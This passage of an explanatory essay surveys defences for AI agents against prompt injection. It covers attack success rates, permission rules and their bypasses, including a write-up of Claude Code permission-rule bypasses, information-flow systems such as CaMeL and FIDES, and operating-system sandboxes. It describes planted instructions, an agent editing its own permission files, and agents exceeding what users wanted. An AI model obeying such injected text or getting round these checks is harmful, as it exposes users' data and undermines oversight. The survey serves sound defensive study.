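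"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions are compatible. A request such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish is split between the system message and the user's message, and the model is trained to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model is trained to answer as though the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. One example might contain a question, a search result with a planted command, and a plain answer to the question as the desired response.

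The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds that were not in its training examples. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

Training like this adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired responses more probable. It doesn't add a step that checks where a sentence came from and discards it if the source lacks authority. The framework marks where each message begins and can strip counterfeit markers out of a web page, so a stranger can't easily forge them. But the markers reach the model in the same stream as everything else, and how much they influence its response depends on what it learned in training. Java's runtime, by contrast, stored each class's protection domain where applets weren't supposed to be able to change it, and the access controller applied a fixed rule to it.

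A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in data. If Ana asks her agent to install a program by following the manual, she wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves her request, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

### How often the attacks succeed

Developers now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that are released with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs separate tests for coding, browsing and operating a computer through its screen. It also uses outside testers, attackers that adapt to the model, and a live bug bounty.

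The setting greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
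| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | Any of 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | Any of 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | Any of 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Any of 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Any of 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by the user | Share of attempts | 0.05% |
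| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in data | Share of attempts | 3.77% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the Gray Swan figures, which come from a security company's benchmark, and also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says that in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card from September, notes a further improvement in resistance to instructions hidden in data.

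The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In the direct attacks, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The hidden attacks arrived through tools, as they would in Ana's email, and succeeded about 75 times as often as the direct ones. They succeeded slightly less often against two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against Sol.

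The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, since they used different attackers and counted different things. Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Fable 5, gives attack success rates in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero. It is more likely that the attackers improved between the Opus tests than that the model got worse.

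A score of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, since at that rate 129 attacks in a row would fail about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about the company's alignment tests, cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

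### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 3.77% success rate that OpenAI measured for hidden attacks on Sol, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 18 attempts, each of which can be as simple as sending an email.

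Repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 were far from independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula for independent attempts predicts that 86% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and practically all of them within 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Evidently every attempt failed in some scenarios, so attacks in others must have succeeded more often than average. Attackers can usually choose the scenario, which lets them do better than the formula predicts, though an attacker limited to a hard scenario will do worse.

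Published percentages are easy to misread for the same reason. Digital Applied's 0.41% comes from a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If it is the share of scenarios that the attacker ever won, the model is very hard to fool. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the attacker would win about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

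An attacker who doesn't need to compromise a particular agent can also spread attempts over many. If 10,000 agents read a single web page with a hidden instruction that works one time in a thousand, about ten of them will obey it.

Added defences have mostly not changed this. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and found that attackers who adapted to each defence could defeat most of them.

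### Britain's argument about confusable deputies

In its December 2025 article, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains why it doesn't expect a complete fix for prompt injection. It compares the problem with an older one, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text into a query and that text contains SQL, the database may execute it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

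The agency argued that a language model offers no such separation, because it treats instructions and data alike as tokens from which it predicts the next one. It concluded that prompt injection may never be preventable the way SQL injection is. It therefore advised designers to reduce the damage a successful injection can do, with safeguards that don't depend on the model, and said that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem might never be fully solved.

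The results for Opus 5 don't refute the agency's claim, because they measure how often attacks work, not whether a guarantee is possible. A future model might mark every token from a web page in a way that no text could forge. The model could then tell where a sentence came from, but it would still have to learn what to do with that information.

The agency's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" suggests a comparison with Java, whose library contained many confused deputies, but the comparison is only partly valid.

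In Java, the deputy was a particular method in the library. It did the same thing every time, so an exploit that worked on one computer worked on every computer with that version of the library. Once somebody found the flaw, a programmer could close that route permanently by correcting the method.

When the deputy is the model, developers have no faulty method to fix. They can add a successful phrasing to the training examples, which makes it and similar phrasings less likely to work. But nobody can inspect the new model to confirm that the attack no longer works, and the training may have weakened the model's resistance to other attacks. Training can also reduce the success of attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a patch to one Java method almost never did. This probably explains why attack success rates have fallen steadily while Java's list of bypasses kept growing.

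Java's deputies, such as a library method that loaded a forbidden class for an applet, also had no way to recognize a suspicious request. A model can often recognize that a request for forty electricity bills is out of place in a message about a gas meter.

In both cases, the deputy has more authority than the person whose request it is carrying out. Hardy's remedy is to change what authority comes with each request, which doesn't require making the deputy harder to confuse.

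### Judging a command by its text

The agent framework can check a tool call with ordinary code before carrying it out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission modes determine whether a call runs and whether the user has to approve it first, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users of such agents can also keep an allowlist of commands that run without asking for approval.

Checking a tool call is straightforward when the tool has a narrow purpose. A call to read one electricity bill contains a bill number that the framework can check. But coding agents mostly use a shell, the program that accepts typed commands on Unix-like systems. A shell command is a short program, and the framework has to predict from its text what it will do.

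| Rule | Assumption behind it | Why the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any line that starts with an approved command | The rest of the line belongs to that command | One line can contain several commands |
| Allow programs that only read files | A program's name reveals what it does | Many have an option that writes a file or starts another program |
| Refuse any command that mentions keys.txt | A file has one name | A command can refer to it through a pattern, a variable or a link |
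| Allow the project's tests | The tests are the ones Ana approved | The agent may have edited them since |

A carefully written framework can handle the first row by splitting the line as the shell would. The second row is harder because it requires knowing every option of every program on the list.

*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (2026), by RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security, describes eight ways to bypass the permission rules in an earlier version of Claude Code. That version ran certain commands it considered read-only without asking the user, unless they included an option on a blocklist. In one case, the blocklist contained the full name of an option for the version-control program Git, but Git also accepts shortened names. Anthropic replaced the blocklist with a list of permitted options, so Claude Code now asks the user before running a command with an option that its programmers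 forgot to list.

Java's maintainers had the same kind of work with the permission checks in their library's methods, but they were checking their own code. An agent framework's checks on shell commands describe the behaviour of programs written by other people, who may add an option in the next release without knowing that the framework depends on its absence. The framework and the shell also interpret the same text separately, and where their interpretations differ, the shell's takes effect. A check in the kernel avoids these problems because the shell has already expanded every pattern and variable by the time a request to open keys.txt reaches the kernel.

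An allowlist restricts little once it includes a general-purpose program. If Ana lets her agent run Python, she has allowed everything Python can do with her account, but an agent that can't run Python is of little use to a programmer.

Permission rules need protection from tampering, as Java's Security Manager did. Claude Code loads its rules from files, and Anthropic warns that a session that can write to those files can add rules that take effect the next time the user starts the program. An agent allowed to edit any file in Ana's home folder can therefore change its own permission rules.

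### Approval prompts and fatigue

When no rule determines whether to allow an action, the framework can prompt Ana to decide, making her the access controller. She is well suited to this in one respect, because she knows what she wanted. But the prompt usually shows her a shell command, and to judge its effect she has to do the same parsing that the framework's rules failed at. Few programmers could do this reliably for a long command with several options.

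She also has to keep doing it all day. People who click "approve" again and again may stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The interruptions also slow the work down, giving people a reason to switch the prompts off.

The evidence for approval fatigue is suggestive. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% were harmless. A better test would measure how often users approve a harmful prompt, and whether they do so more often after a hundred harmless ones.

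Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The increase in automatic approval might reflect fatigue, but the interruptions suggest that some experienced users had stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole, as people tend to do with a competent colleague. Watching is less effective against a command that sends a file in half a second, because the user has little time to interrupt it.

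Web browsers offer better data on how people respond to warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption, which often had an innocent cause, but only 23% of malware warnings. Firefox users clicked through only 7% of malware warnings. People do pay attention to some warnings, but a prompt before every shell command is likely to resemble an encryption warning more than a malware warning.

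In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier, so a hidden instruction in a web page can't reach it directly. Fatigue doesn't affect its reviews, and it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small, and some of those users might have missed more. But the classifier adds a second language model, with its own error rate, to the trusted computing base. Anthropic describes it as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and still recommends isolation for unattended work. It tells users who skip permission checks altogether to always run the agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure.

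### Permitted actions that are unwise

The case for keeping these layers despite their errors is that an agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions, as Anthropic acknowledges in its advice on isolation. An agent that can change a project's files can damage the project, and one that can use the network can leak whatever it can read. No lower boundary will prevent either, because the agent needs both permissions for its work.

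Suppose Ana asks her agent to tidy a project folder, and it is about to delete the only copy of three weeks of her work. The kernel would allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete those files, and a command rule would allow it because they are in the right folder. A well-trained model may recognise that the files look unfinished and ask first. No attacker is trying repeatedly to make the model fail, so a model that gets this right 99% of the time prevents nearly all of the harm.

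Even against attackers, a low success rate is useful if something counts the failed attempts. If a framework suspended an agent after ten attempted injections, an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of getting through first, compared with about 1% for an attacker who succeeds 0.1% of the time. This depends on the framework recognising failed attempts, which is easier if the model reports suspicious text than if it silently ignores it. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to log and watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker may need several attempts to refine an injection.

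Permission prompts work best when they are rare and concern something the user can judge. Ana can't be expected to evaluate forty shell commands a day, but when a single message is about to leave her account with forty bills attached, she can see that she doesn't recognise the address.

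## 2025 to 2026: agent interpreters that track where data came from

When an agent asks Ana to approve an email to an address she doesn't recognise, it would help her to know that the address came from a stranger's message. The agent framework could record this, because every file, email and web page passes through it on the way to the model. Since 2025 researchers have built frameworks that track where data came from and use that record to decide which tool calls to allow. These systems are the best argument for enforcing limits in the framework, since they have more information about an action than the kernel does and don't rely on the model to recognise an attack.

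The method is information-flow control, which Abadi and Fournet had considered impractical for general-purpose runtimes such as Java's.

### Planning before reading

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

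1. A planner model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any emails, files or web pages.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
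4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a short Python function, examines the call and its labels and allows or refuses it.

The planner refers to values by name and never receives their contents, so an instruction hidden in an email reaches only a model that can't act on it.

A value *z* computed from *x* and *y* inherits the restrictions on both. Its sources are those of *x* and *y* combined, and its permitted readers are only the people who may read both, *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

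### The tampered meeting notes

Suppose Ana tells her agent to send Bob the document he asked for, using the address in the meeting notes. Carol, a contractor who was at the meeting, can edit the notes but isn't allowed to read the document. She has replaced Bob's address with her own and added a line telling AI agents to send her Ana's electricity bills too.

The planner writes something like this:

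```
notes    = read_notes("meeting")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = open_document(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

By the last line, the interpreter holds these values:

| Value | Content | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | The altered notes | Meeting notes | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| address | Carol's address | Meeting notes | Ana, Bob, Carol |
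| title | "Budget" | Meeting notes | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| document | The budget | Ana's files, meeting notes | Ana, Bob |

The policy for sending email requires that every recipient be allowed to read the email's contents. Carol isn't allowed to read the budget, so the interpreter refuses the call. If she hadn't changed the notes, the address would have been Bob's and the email would have been sent. Her line about the bills has no effect because the program has no step that opens them.

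A stricter policy could also require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. That would stop Carol even if she were allowed to read the budget. But it would block the email even when nobody has tampered with the notes, because the address Ana asked for is in a file that other people can edit.

### What the labels guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new one. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and otherwise file it, a false due date can still trigger the payment.

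The policies provide the second guarantee, that no tool call runs if its labels violate that tool's policy. Both guarantees depend on the interpreter being correct, the labels being accurate and the user's request being trustworthy.

Neither guarantees that a value is true. Carol could have kept Bob's address and changed the title to that of another document he may read, and Bob would have received the wrong document. An attacker can also make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

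The guarantees are weakest when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. In one standard test, the agent has to make the payment described in a file, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, regard this attack as beyond the scope of information-flow control, because the only way to stop it without judging the text is to block every payment based on an untrusted file. When they ran CaMeL without policies on a similar task, the planner wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, so whoever wrote the file could control them all.

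### The cost in unfinished tasks

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. In CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, the agent completed 53.6% of the tasks when there was no attack, and no attack succeeded. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare this with their own run of GPT-4o without a defence, in which the agent completed 83.0% of the tasks and 57.7% of the attacks succeeded. The comparison is approximate because they couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL used 2.82 times the usual number of input tokens and 2.73 times the usual number of output tokens for the median task.

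Newer models haven't removed this drawback. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, and Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran it on the Slack tasks with four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Tasks | Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
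| Slack | Four models | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another test, in which an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 of them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that planning in advance, even without policies, reduced completion of a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures happened because a result made a step necessary that the planner hadn't foreseen. Better planners should reduce that loss, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

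AgentDojo has become less useful for measuring security, because the latest models resist its attacks unaided. Zhou and colleagues tested four models with the policies of their own system, ELBA, switched off, and all four resisted all 105 Slack attacks. They then forced the model that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 2,940 runs with them. This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score, because it doesn't depend on whether the attacker found persuasive wording.

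Garby and colleagues also point out that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests need a tool call that the plan would not normally contain, so only the other 47 really test the labels.

### Who is calling, and what influenced the value

Java's stack inspection checks the code on the call stack at the time of a request. In Fournet and Gordon's example, an untrusted function returns the name of a secret file to a trusted program and leaves the stack, so the check misses the function when the program tries to use the name. With labels, the file name would still be marked as coming from that function, and a policy could stop the program from using it.

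Gordon also co-wrote "The LLMbda Calculus". The paper defines a small programming language and, unlike CaMeL, has a computer-checked proof that covers every program written in the language, including agents that generate and run code. Roughly, the proof shows that changing untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of what a trusted observer sees, unless the change keeps the program from finishing or the program explicitly accepts an untrusted value.

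Information-flow control suits agents better than it suited Java, because an agent's plan is usually short and much of its running time is spent waiting for models. But the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes existing methods as too slow for many agents that need to respond quickly.

A purpose-built interpreter also exposes much less than the Java runtime did. CaMeL's interpreter supports only part of Python, and its programs can affect the outside world only through the tools they are given. An attacker has no huge library of trusted methods to search for a confused deputy.

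Another difference, which probably matters more, is who writes the program. Whoever wrote a malicious applet controlled the code that attacked the runtime, and could try one library method after another. In CaMeL, the planner writes the program before it sees anything from the attacker, so Carol can only change what the notes contain. She can exploit a flaw in the interpreter only if Ana's request happens to produce a program that triggers it. This protection is weaker if the planner rewrites a failed program after seeing error messages influenced by untrusted data.

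### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the previous results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data has influenced it. Information may go only to people who are allowed to read all of it.

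In the simplest version of this tracking, reading one untrusted email makes the rest of the conversation untrusted, much as history-based access control removes a program's rights after untrusted code has run. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. If the answer can only be yes or no, a policy may let the main model see it, because one bit is unlikely to carry a harmful instruction.

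Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and no attacks. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables helped with every type of task except travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to use untrusted data and the variables mainly made the tasks harder for the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

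With policies on, no genuine attack succeeded, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies. But the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and someone setting up a real agent has no list of the types of data attackers will use.

FIDES also protects secrets only partly. It uses labels to prevent an agent from copying a secret into a message to the wrong person, but an observer may still learn something about the secret from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

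### Where Java's troubles return

Garby and colleagues found several flaws that made CaMeL's interpreter label data incorrectly. For example, an untrusted value could be labeled trusted once it was inserted into a piece of text. A subtler flaw let secrets leak through steps that didn't run. Suppose a program marks Ana as rich, removes the mark if her bank balance is low, and then emails a stranger if the mark is still there. When her balance is high, the removal step doesn't run, so the interpreter never labels the mark as secret. It therefore allows the email, which reveals that she is rich.

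They found another leak outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python code that restarts a failed program. An attacker can learn one bit about a secret from whether a policy blocked a run, and can collect more bits through the restarts. If each run revealed a new bit, 14 runs would be enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since 14 bits can distinguish 16,384 values and there are only 10,000 possible PINs.

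Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, without a record of where the text came from. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

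The third agent was a confused deputy. The researchers fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and data separately. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

To add a new tool server to FIDES, Microsoft's experimental labelling system, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and choose or write a policy. The released version treats a tool's data as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Forgotten permission checks in Java's library had the same effect. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse FIDES's default.

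A model can write the policies, which saves work, but the policies may not transfer to new tasks. In *ActGov* (2026), an agent completed 60% of tasks with policies generated for that kind of task, compared with 76.7% without a defence. With policies generated for a different benchmark, it completed 10%.

### Winning back the lost tasks

Several systems from 2026 try to complete more tasks without giving up the protection. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planner declare in advance that the program may use a particular untrusted value, such as the payment details in a file that Ana has told the agent to follow. Randori first tests its program on simulated tools, so it can correct the program without seeing real untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models,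 both times by replacing the payment file.

ELBA has the model write programs in Haskell, whose type system can reject forbidden operations before the program runs. It completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies, about twice as many as CaMeL.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan skips the approval, CaMeLoT shows the planner that path and has it write a new plan.

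*APPA* (2026), a paper with an author at the company Archestra, describes ways for an agent to continue after a refusal. Its system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which sends the model the full history at every step. An attack that altered screen pixels still got past the strongest additional check.

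### Use outside the laboratory

CaMeL appears to have remained a research system, while FIDES has come closer to everyday use. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced an experimental release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version in GitHub's command-line coding agent, which users have to switch on and which covers only some tools.

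Both versions can prompt the user about a call that violates a policy instead of blocking it. In one of Microsoft's sample policies, the prompt lists the people who would gain access to the information, which is something Ana can judge.

Labels help less when an agent runs an ordinary program. If Ana's coding agent runs a project's tests, the interpreter can mark their output as untrusted, but it can't track what the tests do with her files or stop them from opening keys.txt. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe language-level control as a complement to operating-system sandboxes.

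## 2025 to 2026: operating-system isolation for agents

The kernel can control which files Ana's tests open, and by 2026 three of the best-known coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, used it to control file access.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, adopted operating-system isolation because of problems with command allowlists. Its developers noticed that users who allowed a shell, or even the file-search program `find`, were giving the agent more power than they intended. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the developers chose to let commands run automatically in a sandbox without network access rather than write ever finer rules for each command.

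### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. It covers the shell commands the model runs, and users have to switch it on. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, Apple's mechanism for enforcing sandbox profiles. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a program that starts a command inside new namespaces and needs no administrator rights. On Windows it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

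By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. It can read almost every file on the computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes files holding passwords and keys unless the user blocks them. Read access is probably this broad for convenience, since compilers and other tools keep their files in many places on the disk.

Some files inside the project folder stay read-only whatever the user allows, including Claude Code's own settings, the shell's start-up files and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). If a sandboxed command could edit these files, it could leave behind a script that later runs outside the sandbox.

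**Network.** On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to anything. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection. Commands reach the network through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic and checks each requested server's name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code prompts the user when a command needs a new domain.

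The sandbox sets environment variables that direct commands to the proxy, but a program can ignore them. A program that does gets no connection, because the kernel gives it no other route. Security therefore doesn't depend on these variables, just as Chromium's didn't depend on its altered Windows functions.

The proxy also looks up the address behind an allowed name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or to certain internal addresses. This check guards against dishonest name servers, a problem that Java's applet sandbox also had in 1996 and that still has no complete solution at this level. OpenAI warns that the similar check in Codex reduces the risk without eliminating it, and advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to control traffic at a lower layer too.

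Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that every program a command starts inherits the command's limits. This removes one difficulty with judging commands by their text. Even if the agent has edited the tests since Ana approved them, the kernel applies the same limits to whatever they start.

Claude Code deliberately lets commands run outside the sandbox in two cases. First, if a command fails in the sandbox, the model may propose running it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier approves the second attempt, or an existing allow rule for that command approves it without a prompt. Second, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Java's library similarly proceeded without permission checks when it found no Security Manager. Users can turn off both behaviours, and a company can do so for all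 its programmers.

### What the 84% counts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented the sandbox as both a defence and a remedy for approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. If Ana had been answering 50 prompts a day, she would now answer 8.

The figure measures how much the sandbox reduced prompts, not how many attacks or accidents it prevented, so it would be just as high if the sandbox had a serious hole in it. It also comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and habits may differ from those of other users.

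Some of the missing prompts concerned actions that the sandbox doesn't prevent. When users let sandboxed commands run automatically, a command can change project files without a prompt, even in a mode where Claude Code's file-editing tool would have prompted first. In exchange, Ana gets a limit that works whether or not she is paying attention. She may also give the eight remaining prompts more thought than she gave the fifty, but a count of prompts can't establish that.

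### Codex and Cursor

The other two agents have arrived at nearly the same design, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes commands by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| macOS mechanism | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap | bubblewrap with seccomp | Landlock, or else bubblewrap |
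| Writable by default | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network by default | No domain until someone approves it | Off | A long list of sites that programmers use |

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process give up access to parts of the file system. It can restrict particular paths, which a seccomp filter can't.

The network defaults differ most. Cursor's list of allowed domains spares users many prompts because an agent can install packages straight away, but it includes dozens of domains that a user might not have chosen. Codex has a proxy with domain rules, but it is off by default. A user who turns on the network without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access.

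Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and works in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so it can install the software the project needs. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work, so an instruction injected while the agent is working cannot make it leak them. The agent also works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

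### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Commands run under Seatbelt, bubblewrap or Landlock still use the kernel of the user's machine, so a flaw in that kernel may be enough to let them escape. Several heavier options provide more separation.

A container also shares the host's kernel, so it relies on much the same code being correct. Its advantage is that it can hold the whole agent, along with its tools and helper programs. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that sandboxing only the agent's process is the wrong approach, because the agent constantly needs the host for basic tasks such as installing packages. Docker has an interest in this argument because it sells container software, but Anthropic's documentation supports it on one point. The docker command doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need it have to run it outside.

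gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. It reimplements much of Linux as an ordinary program, so that when untrusted code makes a system call, gVisor handles it, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes. An attacker has to take control of gVisor first and then find a flaw in whatever part of the host's kernel gVisor itself can reach. Its developers chose the language Go to avoid some of the mistakes that are common in kernels.

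By gVisor's own account, each system call takes longer and some programs don't work. gVisor's *Production guide* says to expect slowdowns in databases and other programs that read, write or communicate a lot, but little or none in programs that mostly compute. A coding agent does both kinds of work. Compiling a large project means opening thousands of small files, so it probably slows down more than a long calculation would.

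Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor that runs Amazon's microVMs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a way to run many customers' code on one server. It stays small by simulating very little hardware, and has 50,000 lines of Rust, which Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* puts at 96% less than QEMU, a widely used monitor. A separate program confines Firecracker before the microVM starts, so an attacker who takes over the monitor is still inside another sandbox.

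| | Code that must be correct | Start-up | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, which programs call directly | Hundreds of milliseconds, by Cloudflare's estimate | No second kernel to hold |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, with the host's behind it | Like an ordinary process, according to its developers | Taken from the host as needed, as in a container |
| Firecracker | The 50,000-line monitor and the host kernel's support for virtual machines | 100 to 150 milliseconds | 3 to 5 MB for the monitor |

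The Firecracker figures come from *Firecracker* and from slides by Amazon Web Services (2019). In the slides, the company promises a launch in under 125 milliseconds. QEMU's memory overhead was 131 MB.

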